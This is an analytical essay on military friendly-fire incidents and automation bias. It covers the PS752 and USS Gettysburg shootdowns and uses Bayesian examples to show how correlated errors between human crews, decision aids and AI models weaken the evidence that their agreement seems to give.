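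Iran's civil aviation investigators wrote in their final report, published in March 2021, that the crew had moved their launcher, which carries its own radar, and had failed to realign it properly with north. Every bearing on the display was therefore off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was approaching from the direction of Tehran's international airport, southeast of the unit, but appeared to be coming from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to his command center, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the authorization that his procedures required.

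In this account, the equipment gave a false bearing and the operator judged the airliner to be a threat, whereas in the Patriot cases the machine itself identified the aircraft as a missile. The false bearing mattered because it hid the most obvious innocent explanation. An aircraft climbing away from a busy airport is probably an airliner, while one approaching the capital from an unexpected direction, on that particular night, is much easier to take for an attack.

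But misalignment can explain only part of the error. It rotates a track around the launcher without changing the aircraft's height, speed or rate of climb. Cruise missiles generally fly low, and this aircraft was climbing steadily. The operator either did not look at that evidence, gave it too little weight, or interpreted it to fit what he expected. Without recordings from inside the vehicle, nobody outside Iran can tell which, so the case can't be counted as scenario fulfillment.

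A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government reported in June 2021. It had no access to the launcher or its crew and worked from other evidence, including intelligence. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down the airliner and concluded that an operator had probably mistaken it for a hostile target. Iran's investigators agreed on both points but concentrated on the errors of one unit, whereas the Canadians held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the conditions in which those errors could kill people. The most important of these conditions was that Iran had kept its airspace open to airliners while its missile crews were on high alert.

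### USS Gettysburg and the jets nobody expected

Just before midnight GMT on December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet whose crew had ejected moments before. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command announced the release in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

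The Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect missiles. Air Force Times reports that Yemen's Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. The Truman had launched its first strikes on Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew mistook the first Super Hornet for another of these cruise missiles.

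They also believed that no friendly aircraft were left in the air. As jets returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg thought all the jets had landed. The ship's system tagged the two Super Hornets as "unknown" rather than "friendly," so it did not contradict the crew. Neither news account reports whether software or a person first called them missiles, so it is unclear whether the crew's decision aids had the same bias as the crew.

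The systems for tracking and identifying aircraft failed in several ways at once. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had intermittent faults, including stale replies on the display and a failure to show Mode 5, the successor to the Mode IV that had performed badly in 2003. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead had problems with its radar.

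The investigators used the phrase "expectation and false belief" for the crew's belief that Link 16 and IFF were working, not for an expectation of attack, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding of scenario fulfillment. The false belief may have been just as dangerous, though. An officer who thinks IFF is working will treat a missing reply as strong evidence against a friendly aircraft, but would ignore it if they knew the system was broken. According to TWZ, the watchstanders on duty did not know about the fault because reports of it had not gone properly up the chain of command.

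Rushed training is the other main explanation. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It rejoined the other ships in the Red Sea on December 18 and took no part in planning the strikes. Joint training before the deployment had included a two-day group sail, and an official complained that there was never time to stop and fix what didn't work. On the night of the shootdown, the air-defense plan went out without full approval and did not reach every unit. When the carrier reassigned strike jets to intercept drones and missiles, the Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

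The Navy's summary, which SeaWaves reprinted, emphasizes these human factors. It lists too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the captain hard enough to stop him. People elsewhere had some of the information that might have stopped him. At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the group had been told there was a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes later.

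The investigators concluded that bad equipment did not excuse the captain's decision. They judged it wrong given all the information available to him, and called it neither responsible nor prudent. (Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* has "reasonable" instead of "responsible.") The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. But the investigators also wrote that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

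### Can training and equipment explain these cases without expectation?

Most of the inquiries give training and equipment more weight than expectation, with good evidence. The Tornado board concluded that a Mode IV reply from a working transponder would have prevented both the missile label and the launch. A working IFF system on the Gettysburg would have correctly identified the Super Hornets. The role of expectation can't be tested in a comparable way, because nobody can repeat the events with a calmer crew.

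Yet a broken transponder only leaves an aircraft unidentified. In each case, the aircraft was then mistaken for the threat that people had prepared for. With the Tornado, the computer made that mistake, because its criteria treated a descending object with no transponder reply as an anti-radiation missile. With PS752, the operator apparently made it. With the Gettysburg, it is unclear from the published accounts who or what made it.

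The Navy's findings also suggest that faulty equipment alone was not enough to cause the shootdown. Officials told reporters that the IFF software problem existed across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Officials also said that more than 30 warships had taken part in the same kind of sustained combat. Many of those crews must have faced missing replies while expecting missiles, yet they did not shoot down their own jets. The Gettysburg differed because it had worked little with the strike group and its crew had a false belief about the aircraft still flying. Better coordination would have corrected that belief directly, so poor training is better understood here as the reason a false expectation survived than as a competing explanation for the shootdown.

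Expectation alone does not explain these accidents. Patriot crews throughout Iraq expected missiles, but they fired on friendly aircraft only twice. A tense crew with a shared expectation usually identifies the target correctly or holds its fire. The accidents happened when the evidence that would normally correct a crew's mistake was missing or came from the same faulty source as the mistake.

The cases also suggest that shifting control between the machine and the crew, in either direction, would not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues found that the Army had relied more on the computer and the Navy more on its people, and both services shot down American jets. Neither the crew that shot down the Tornado nor the Gettysburg's captain had a working, independent way to confirm that an aircraft was friendly.

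Inquiries also tend to find causes that the investigators can act on or are trained to see. Central Command cited a British transponder, while the British board mainly cited the Patriot. Hawley, a psychologist, emphasizes training and overtrust, and a study of software procurement emphasizes procurement. None of these accounts is necessarily wrong, but the number of causes listed shows little about how much each one contributed. Only the British summary is at all clear about what would have changed the outcome.

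### The losses of 2026

Two incidents from this year's war with Iran look similar, but too little is known about either to say whether a machine or an expectation misled anyone.

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the night of March 1, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake. President Trump blamed Patriot missiles. TWZ reported in March 2026 that the Wall Street Journal's sources instead described a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 firing three missiles. TWZ could not confirm this, but thought the visible damage and the survival of all the crews fitted smaller air-to-air missiles better than a large surface-to-air missile.

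Central Command's statement does not rule out the Journal's version, because "air defenses" could include a fighter. The difference matters because a Patriot crew relies on a computer's classification far more than a pilot does, since the pilot may be able to see the target. Ryan reported in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that officials had not confirmed the fighter account and that Central Command declined to comment further.

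On December 4, a US aircraft shot down a US F-16 near Iran, and the F-16's pilot ejected. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports that the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" but would not call it friendly fire. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) uses that term and cites Central Command. The military has not said what the crew that fired thought they were shooting at, or what their instruments showed.

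## How much does agreement between a crew and its aid prove?

Before the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, operators became more confident because several batteries reported the same missile. Such agreement deserves less confidence if the people and machines tend to misidentify the same aircraft.

Suppose one contact in ten is hostile, so the prior odds are 1:9. The crew labels 90 percent of hostile contacts as hostile, but also 20 percent of harmless ones. The decision aid labels 90 percent of hostile contacts and 10 percent of harmless ones as hostile. A hostile label therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5, if it comes from the crew, and 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9, if it comes from the aid. If their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 4.5 × 9, or 40.5. When both label a contact as hostile, the odds that it is hostile rise from 1:9 to 4.5:1, a probability of about 82 percent.

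Now suppose the aid raises a false alarm on 45 percent of the harmless aircraft that the crew gets wrong, instead of 10 percent. Both accuracies stay the same, and the crew and the aid still detect hostile contacts independently. Both now call 9 percent of harmless aircraft hostile (0.20 × 0.45), up from 2 percent. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.81 ÷ 0.09, or 9, and the probability that the contact is hostile falls to 50 percent, the same as if we had only the aid's call.

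The table shows what happens with 1,000 contacts, 100 of them hostile.

| Who says "hostile" | Hostile contacts | Harmless contacts, independent errors | Harmless contacts, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81 | 18 | 81 |
| Only the crew | 9 | 162 | 99 |
| Only the aid | 9 | 72 | 9 |
| Neither | 1 | 648 | 711 |

In each of the last two columns, the crew makes 180 false alarms and the aid makes 90. Testing them separately would give the same results in both cases, so it would not show whether their agreement meant 82 percent or 50 percent.

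In the second case, the crew's agreement adds no evidence, because the crew calls 81 of the aid's 90 false alarms hostile. That is 90 percent, the same rate as for real attackers. If the aid classifies a contact as hostile and the crew does not, the chance of an attack is 11 percent with independent errors but 50 percent with shared ones. A captain who wrongly assumed independence would therefore trust agreement too much and might also dismiss a lone warning from the aid too easily.

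### The general formula

Call the two detection rates d₁ and d₂ and the two false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂. The likelihood ratio of two "hostile" calls is:

(d₁ × d₂ + a) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ + b)

Here a and b are covariances. a is how much more often both judges call a hostile contact hostile than they would if they were independent, and b is the same quantity for harmless contacts. In the example, a is 0 and b is 0.07. Dividing b by √(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)), which is 0.12, gives a correlation of 0.58.

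Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine two diagnostic tests, and *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the same covariance terms. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* warns that these terms are hard to estimate from studies that evaluated each test separately.

A fairly small overlap already does a lot of damage:

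| Share of the crew's false alarms that the aid repeats | Correlation on harmless contacts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0 | 40.5 | 82% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 20.3 | 69% |
| 30% | 0.33 | 13.5 | 60% |
| 45% | 0.58 | 9 | 50% |
| 50% (the maximum) | 0.67 | 8.1 | 47% |

In the bottom row, agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the aid alone, because the crew agrees with all of the aid's false alarms but only 90 percent of its correct detections. If instead the crew and the aid never raised a false alarm on the same aircraft, their agreement would be conclusive.

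### What did research on alarms find?

Psychologists studied this problem well before modern AI, in people who monitor a cockpit or a power plant with an automatic alarm. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled the person and the alarm as detectors watching "partially correlated noisy channels." Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to best balance detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. According to the model, that threshold is not the best one for the person and the alarm together, and the best one depends on how busy the person is.

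An operator with time to check each alert can weed out false alarms but may never look at a contact the alarm missed, so a more sensitive alarm makes sense. But an overloaded operator may start ignoring a sensitive alarm. And checking weeds out a false alarm only if whatever caused it doesn't also mislead the operator.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested the effect of shared information directly. Participants watched for abnormal states alongside an automatic alarm while also doing a tracking task. The more a participant's information depended on the alarm's, the worse participant and alarm together became at telling normal states from abnormal ones. The alarm was not always worth having, especially when the two sets of information were most dependent, a condition the researchers thought was probably closer to real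 life.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With the earlier threat score, a judge who draws the line halfway between harmless and hostile aircraft misclassifies 16 percent of each group. If two equally good judges average their scores, the gap between the groups, which was 2 standard deviations, becomes:

2 × √(2 ÷ (1 + correlation))

The error rate falls to 8 percent with no correlation and to 12 percent with a correlation of 0.5, but stays at 16 percent with perfect correlation.

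### Do people and machines make different mistakes?

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared how people and image-recognition networks classified distorted photographs. The 145 human participants sorted images into 16 categories, including airplanes, birds and boats, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks classified the same 4,800 images. The researchers then estimated how strongly the underlying scores of people and networks were correlated, given the correct answer. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

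In the averaging formula, adding a second judge with a correlation of 0.7 to the first reduces the error rate from 16 to 14 percent, and adding one with a correlation of 0.4 reduces it to 12 percent. So a machine can help a person more than another person would, even if the machine is somewhat less accurate. But Steyvers and colleagues found that a person and a machine together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines only when the person and the machine were about equally good. They concluded that AI advice should be accurate and "as independent as possible from human judgment".

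They also found that confidence ratings improved accuracy. On the most distorted images, combining only the two labels gave 64 percent accuracy, while adding both judges' confidence gave 72 percent. A display that shows only "hostile" leaves out the confidence rating.

I would not assume that the correlation between a crew and its aid is as low as 0.4. The participants classified the photographs on their own, and the researchers combined the answers afterward. The people and the networks had not received the same intelligence warning. An air-defense crew, by contrast, usually sees the aid's label before deciding, and both may already have drawn on the same source.

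Newer models do not necessarily make the same mistakes as people. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) examined 147 questions from Spanish medical and other health exams on which the most popular human answer was wrong. People got 24 percent of these questions right, and the models about 80 percent. When the models made mistakes on the exams, they chose the most popular wrong answer 64 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers expected given how plausible the wrong options were.

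Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a hint of the opposite. Three older models tended to misjudge the same topics that human forecasters had misjudged before ChatGPT came out, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests the models inherited human biases from their training data. But the correlation is based on only five topics, so it could easily be a coincidence.

### Would a second AI model catch the first one's mistakes?

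A navy worried about a shared expectation might buy a second model from another company and compare the answers. Software engineers had a similar idea decades ago: have several teams write the same program and use the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 versions of a program for launching an interceptor. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, independently written versions often had similar errors, so extra versions may add some reliability but do not multiply it.

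Language models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time; random picks would have matched 33 percent of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

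Random guessing is a weak comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. The pairs whose writing differed most in its underlying patterns still overlapped in their errors more than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore help, although they did not test whether it improves a panel's decisions.

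Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts these correlations into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Together, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The sentences were often ambiguous, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Larger panels do little better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found only about two effective votes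 among 32 models, and *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found 2.6 among 21. The correlations in *SynthAVE* were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using models from different developers helped somewhat.

In the air-defense example, the aid's "hostile" call raised the probability of an attack to 50 percent. A second, equally accurate aid that agreed would raise it to 90 percent if the two were independent. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39 on both hostile and harmless contacts, it would raise it to 68 percent. The second aid would still be useful, but much less than its accuracy suggests. (These correlations come from text tasks, and radar classifiers could differ in either direction.)

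Some evidence also favors panels. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from several developers solve each problem separately. On 30 hard competition math problems, the panel's favored answer was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a majority vote among twelve attempts by one model. Wrong answers to math problems tend to scatter, so a repeated answer is probably right. But on a broad test with up to ten options per question, the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer 14 percent of the time. An aircraft's identity leaves even less room for wrong answers to scatter, because if the only choices are "hostile" and "harmless," two judges who are both wrong will always agree.

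*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. These figures are hard to interpret without the models' error rates. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two independent models would overlap by 5 percent when each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and by 18 percent when each is wrong 30 percent of the time.

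A second source of data is probably a better check than a second model using the same data. Two models can share a blind spot, and neither can correct a false radar track that both receive as input.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

*Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts a false alarm on September 26, 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported an American missile launch, then four more. This conflicted with his training, which had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he correctly reported a false alarm.

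A likelihood ratio can explain his doubt. Suppose only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while nearly every false alarm would show that few. The likelihood ratio for the low number would then be about 0.01, enough to offset an alarm that had made an attack 100 times as likely. The four later reports should also have counted for less than the first, because they came from the same satellites and software.

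It is less clear whether Petrov relied only on his expectation or also had independent evidence. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) notes that his interviews differ. He said in some that the operators watching the monitors had not confirmed the launch, which helped him decide, but in others that he was forbidden to use their information.

The article also gives reasons to doubt that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The satellite system was still being tested, and his duty was to report alarms, not to judge them. A higher command center would have checked the warning against other sensors, and he had no authority to launch missiles. Soviet forces at the time also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. Still, he correctly judged the alarm to be false when the computer did not, and he could not be sure how his superiors would act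 on his report.

Petrov's expectation made him a useful check on the machine, but that expectation could have been wrong. If the United States had begun with a small strike, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. An officer who doubts every alarm is not an independent judge either, because his answer doesn't depend on whether the alarm is true.

### What would a military have to measure?

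To find out how much agreement proves, a military would need to record, for each contact, what the crew thought before seeing the aid's answer, what the aid's answer was, and what the aircraft turned out to be. If the crew sees the aid's answer first, the record mixes errors that the crew and the aid would have made independently with errors the crew adopted from the aid. The two kinds of error need different remedies.

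Without the contacts' true identities, records of agreement are not enough to work out how much agreement proves. They give four counts (contacts called hostile by both, only the crew, only the aid, or neither), and only three of these are independent once the total is known. The formula has seven unknowns: the share of hostile contacts, two detection rates, two false-alarm rates and two covariances. A high rate of agreement on "hostile" could mean many attackers or many shared false alarms.

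The sample also has to contain enough mistakes. In the example, 100 harmless contacts would produce about two joint false alarms if errors were independent and nine if they were shared, so a count of five would be weak evidence for either. With 900 contacts, the expected counts are 18 and 81, which are easy to tell apart. But if the crew and the aid were each wrong about only one harmless aircraft in a hundred, independent errors would coincide about once in 10,000 contacts. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalyzed comparisons of people and image classifiers and found that many measured differences between models were too uncertain to rank them.

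Simulators can supply more cases with known identities. But testers would have to measure errors both with and without a threat warning, because a warning that makes both the crew and the aid quicker to call a contact hostile can make their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose the crew's false-alarm rate is 35 percent under a warning and 5 percent otherwise, while the aid's is 19 percent and 1 percent. If half of harmless contacts appear under each condition, the averages are still 20 and 10 percent. Even if the errors are independent within each condition, and detection stays at 90 percent, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 12 under a warning and 1,620 without one. Using the average rates would overstate the evidence under a warning, when the crew most needs an accurate estimate.

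It is unclear whether any military has published such figures. The Defense Science Board's numbers for Patriot cover sorties and engagements, not how often crews and computers made the same mistake. The Navy threat-rating program's correlation with experienced personnel does not separate the judgments both got right from those both got wrong. A military might have good reason to keep a list of shared errors secret, since an enemy could use it to fool both the crew and the machine. It could still publish the overall correlation without the cases behind it.

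## How often do people in military and security tasks follow a wrong aid?

*What is Human in Judgment?* by Kahn and colleagues reports an experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point in which cadets identified aircraft, received advice, and could then change their answers. When an AI gave wrong advice about an aircraft that was fairly easy to identify, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time. Civilians of similar age and education did so about 18 percent of the time.

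Those rates count only people who changed their answer. They leave out the errors that a shared expectation would cause, where a cadet was already wrong and the AI agreed.

### How did the West Point experiment work?

In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets from a mandatory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of extra credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

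Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to check: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In the five easy rounds, the researchers hid part of the aircraft but left enough visible to identify it. In the five hard rounds, they hid one of the three features completely, so participants could not check the advice by looking.

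After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice and could then keep their answer or change it. The advice came in eight versions:

- The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or was "still undergoing testing."
- The advice was either right or wrong.

In the ninth condition, the control, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

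| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (estimated) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues report automation bias rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but the denominators seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the paper. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent are more useful because they come from a statistical model that covers only wrong advice, and right advice can't lead anyone into an error. The model also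 adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and experience with it.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative because they include every round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch. Such rounds made up 44 or 45 percent of the total, and the AI was right in about half of all rounds. If every such round were a rejection, both groups would have rejected about nine in ten pieces of good advice. A simpler explanation is that many participants had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. But they also conclude that participants were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, and these figures don't support that.

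### Were the cadets better judges of advice?

The cadets responded to how well tested the adviser supposedly was. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate either way, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. (The paper's summary tables show overall switching rates about twice as high as these, without explaining why, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the percentages.)

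Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. They interpret the cadets' greater trust in the tested adviser as a sign of good calibration, meaning that trust matched accuracy. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the cadets matched their trust to a description that didn't predict accuracy. An army that tells its crews a system is thoroughly tested should expect them to follow it more often, including when it is wrong.

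An adviser that is wrong half the time provides no information when there are only two possible answers. Participants would have done best to ignore it, but they had no way of knowing that. Real aids are wrong much less often, which may make people rely on them more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The 8 percent rate could therefore be too low for a good aid. If an aid were wrong in 2 percent of cases and its crew followed it in 40 percent of those, the crew would make fewer such errors overall than the cadets did but would catch a much smaller share of the aid's mistakes.

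It is also unclear why the cadets did better than the public. The paper suggests that military education and training with AI helped. In the statistical model, attending West Point predicted who would follow wrong advice, but experience with AI and practice scores did not, so these data do not show that the cadets' knowledge of AI made the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the volunteers may have been more careful than their classmates.

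Another weakness of the comparison is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying an aircraft from its shape requires no technical knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI. But in those three years, many young people began using chatbots and saw them make confident mistakes, which could make anyone slower to accept wrong advice, with or without military training. Testing civilian students in 2025 would have avoided the problem.

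Kahn and colleagues also note that their experiment covers errors of commission but not errors of omission, such as overlooking a threat that the aid did not flag. The participants were cadets who answered a survey and had never had to defend a ship. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and people later in their careers.

### How many errors did the experiment not count?

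There were only two possible answers, so when the AI and the participant's first answer were both wrong, they agreed. The participant usually had no reason to switch, so the round did not count as automation bias. The paper does not report how often this happened, but its other figures allow a rough estimate.

Suppose the AI was wrong in exactly half of the easy rounds, and participants' first answers were as accurate as in practice.

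| Easy rounds with wrong AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 258 | 796 |
| First answer right, so the AI disagreed | 199 | 414 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| First answer wrong, so the AI agreed | 59 | 382 |

On these assumptions, about three-quarters of the wrong final answers in both groups came from people whose first answer was wrong and who then saw the AI give the same answer, though a few such people may have changed their minds anyway. The true number of these cases could be higher, because participants had no time limit in the practice rounds and only seconds in the real ones. The researchers recorded every first answer, so they could replace this estimate with an exact count.

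The table also shows more clearly how persuasive the wrong advice was. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, cadets gave up that answer about 10 percent of the time and the public about 35 percent.

In a real operations room, the uncounted errors could be a larger share of the total. The researchers chose the AI's mistakes at random, so it was no more likely to be wrong about aircraft that confused the cadets. Suppose instead that a shared expectation makes the two err on the same aircraft, so that the cadets' first answer is also wrong in 60 percent of the cases the AI gets wrong, up from 23 percent. If they still give in to 10 percent of wrong advice that contradicts them, this happens:

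| When the AI is wrong | Errors at random | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The cadet switches to a wrong answer | 8% | 4% |
| The cadet's final answer is wrong | 31% | 64% |

Measured automation bias falls by half while wrong identifications double, so a military that judged an aid by how often its crews switched to wrong answers would conclude that the situation had improved. The experiment also does not show whether the AI's agreement made anyone more confident, because participants did not rate their confidence.

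### What did the nine-country survey find?

The comparison group came from a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) used the same aircraft task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to find out who relies on AI advice. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

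The results roughly followed this curve. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 percent in the middle, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The fall is less certain than the rise because few respondents scored near the top of the index of knowledge and experience. About three-quarters scored below 0.31 out of 1.

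People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. Participants relied most on a well-tested human analyst, whom even the best of them followed about 24 percent of the time. But if the adviser was still in training, they preferred an AI to a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest people think even an unfinished algorithm is better than an unprepared human.

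Switching measures reliance, not automation bias. A person who never switches would look immune to bad advice but also reject all the good advice. Horowitz and Kahn therefore checked which switches corrected a mistake and which replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people with low practice scores, about half the switches were corrections for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for those who knew a lot. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps, though it covers only people who were bad at the task.

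Participants did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing and defers to an adviser described as having "extensive testing" is making a reasonable choice, even if the advice turns out to be wrong, so calling it automation bias uses the term too loosely.

West Point cadets scored much higher during practice than comparable civilians and followed wrong advice less than half as often. These results suggest that military personnel perform differently on this task, although Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect a difference. Their survey is therefore a better guide to how reliance varies among civilians than to how often a trained crew would follow a wrong aid.

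### What did earlier work on combat identification aids find?

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had university students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, but it also made them rely on the aid when they shouldn't have.

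Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid for soldiers that works much like IFF. It recognizes a friendly soldier who carries a working transponder and labels everyone else "unknown." An "unknown" person could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with broken equipment. The 24 participants adjusted their decisions to the aid's reliability better when the researchers told them how reliable it was.

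The "unknown" label can mislead without being wrong. The aid correctly reports that it received no reply, and the soldier concludes that the target is an enemy. An experiment that counts only false labels would miss this error, although it resembles the one that killed the British Tornado crew in 2003.

### Does an algorithm's verdict change what people see?

Border officers and police often compare two photographs of faces after software has classified them as a match or a non-match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested whether that result affects the reviewer's judgment. Volunteers rated how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw an earlier verdict, supposedly from a computer or another person.

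The labels shifted the ratings by about one step on the scale, whichever source they supposedly came from. Yet volunteers could tell matching pairs from different ones equally well with or without a label. In signal detection terms, the labels changed their criterion but not their sensitivity. Volunteers still used the faces, but they needed less evidence to agree with the label than to disagree with it.

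Suppose, for example, that pairs of faces from different people average 0 on a similarity score and pairs from the same person average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who calls every pair above 1 a match makes errors on 16 percent of both kinds. If a "match" label from the software lowers the reviewer's threshold to 0.5, the reviewer will wrongly accept 31 percent of the different-person pairs that the software has mislabeled. The error rate on same-person pairs will fall from 16 to 7 percent.

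This shift is reasonable if the reviewer makes the final decision and the software is usually right. It causes trouble if someone else treats the reviewer as a second opinion, because the software's verdict then counts twice, once directly and once through the reviewer's lower threshold. A captain has the same problem when an aid gives a label and an operator who has seen that label agrees with it.

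The experiment also suggests that operators can study the display carefully and still be too ready to accept the aid's conclusion, so checking whether they looked at the evidence does not show whether they judged it independently.

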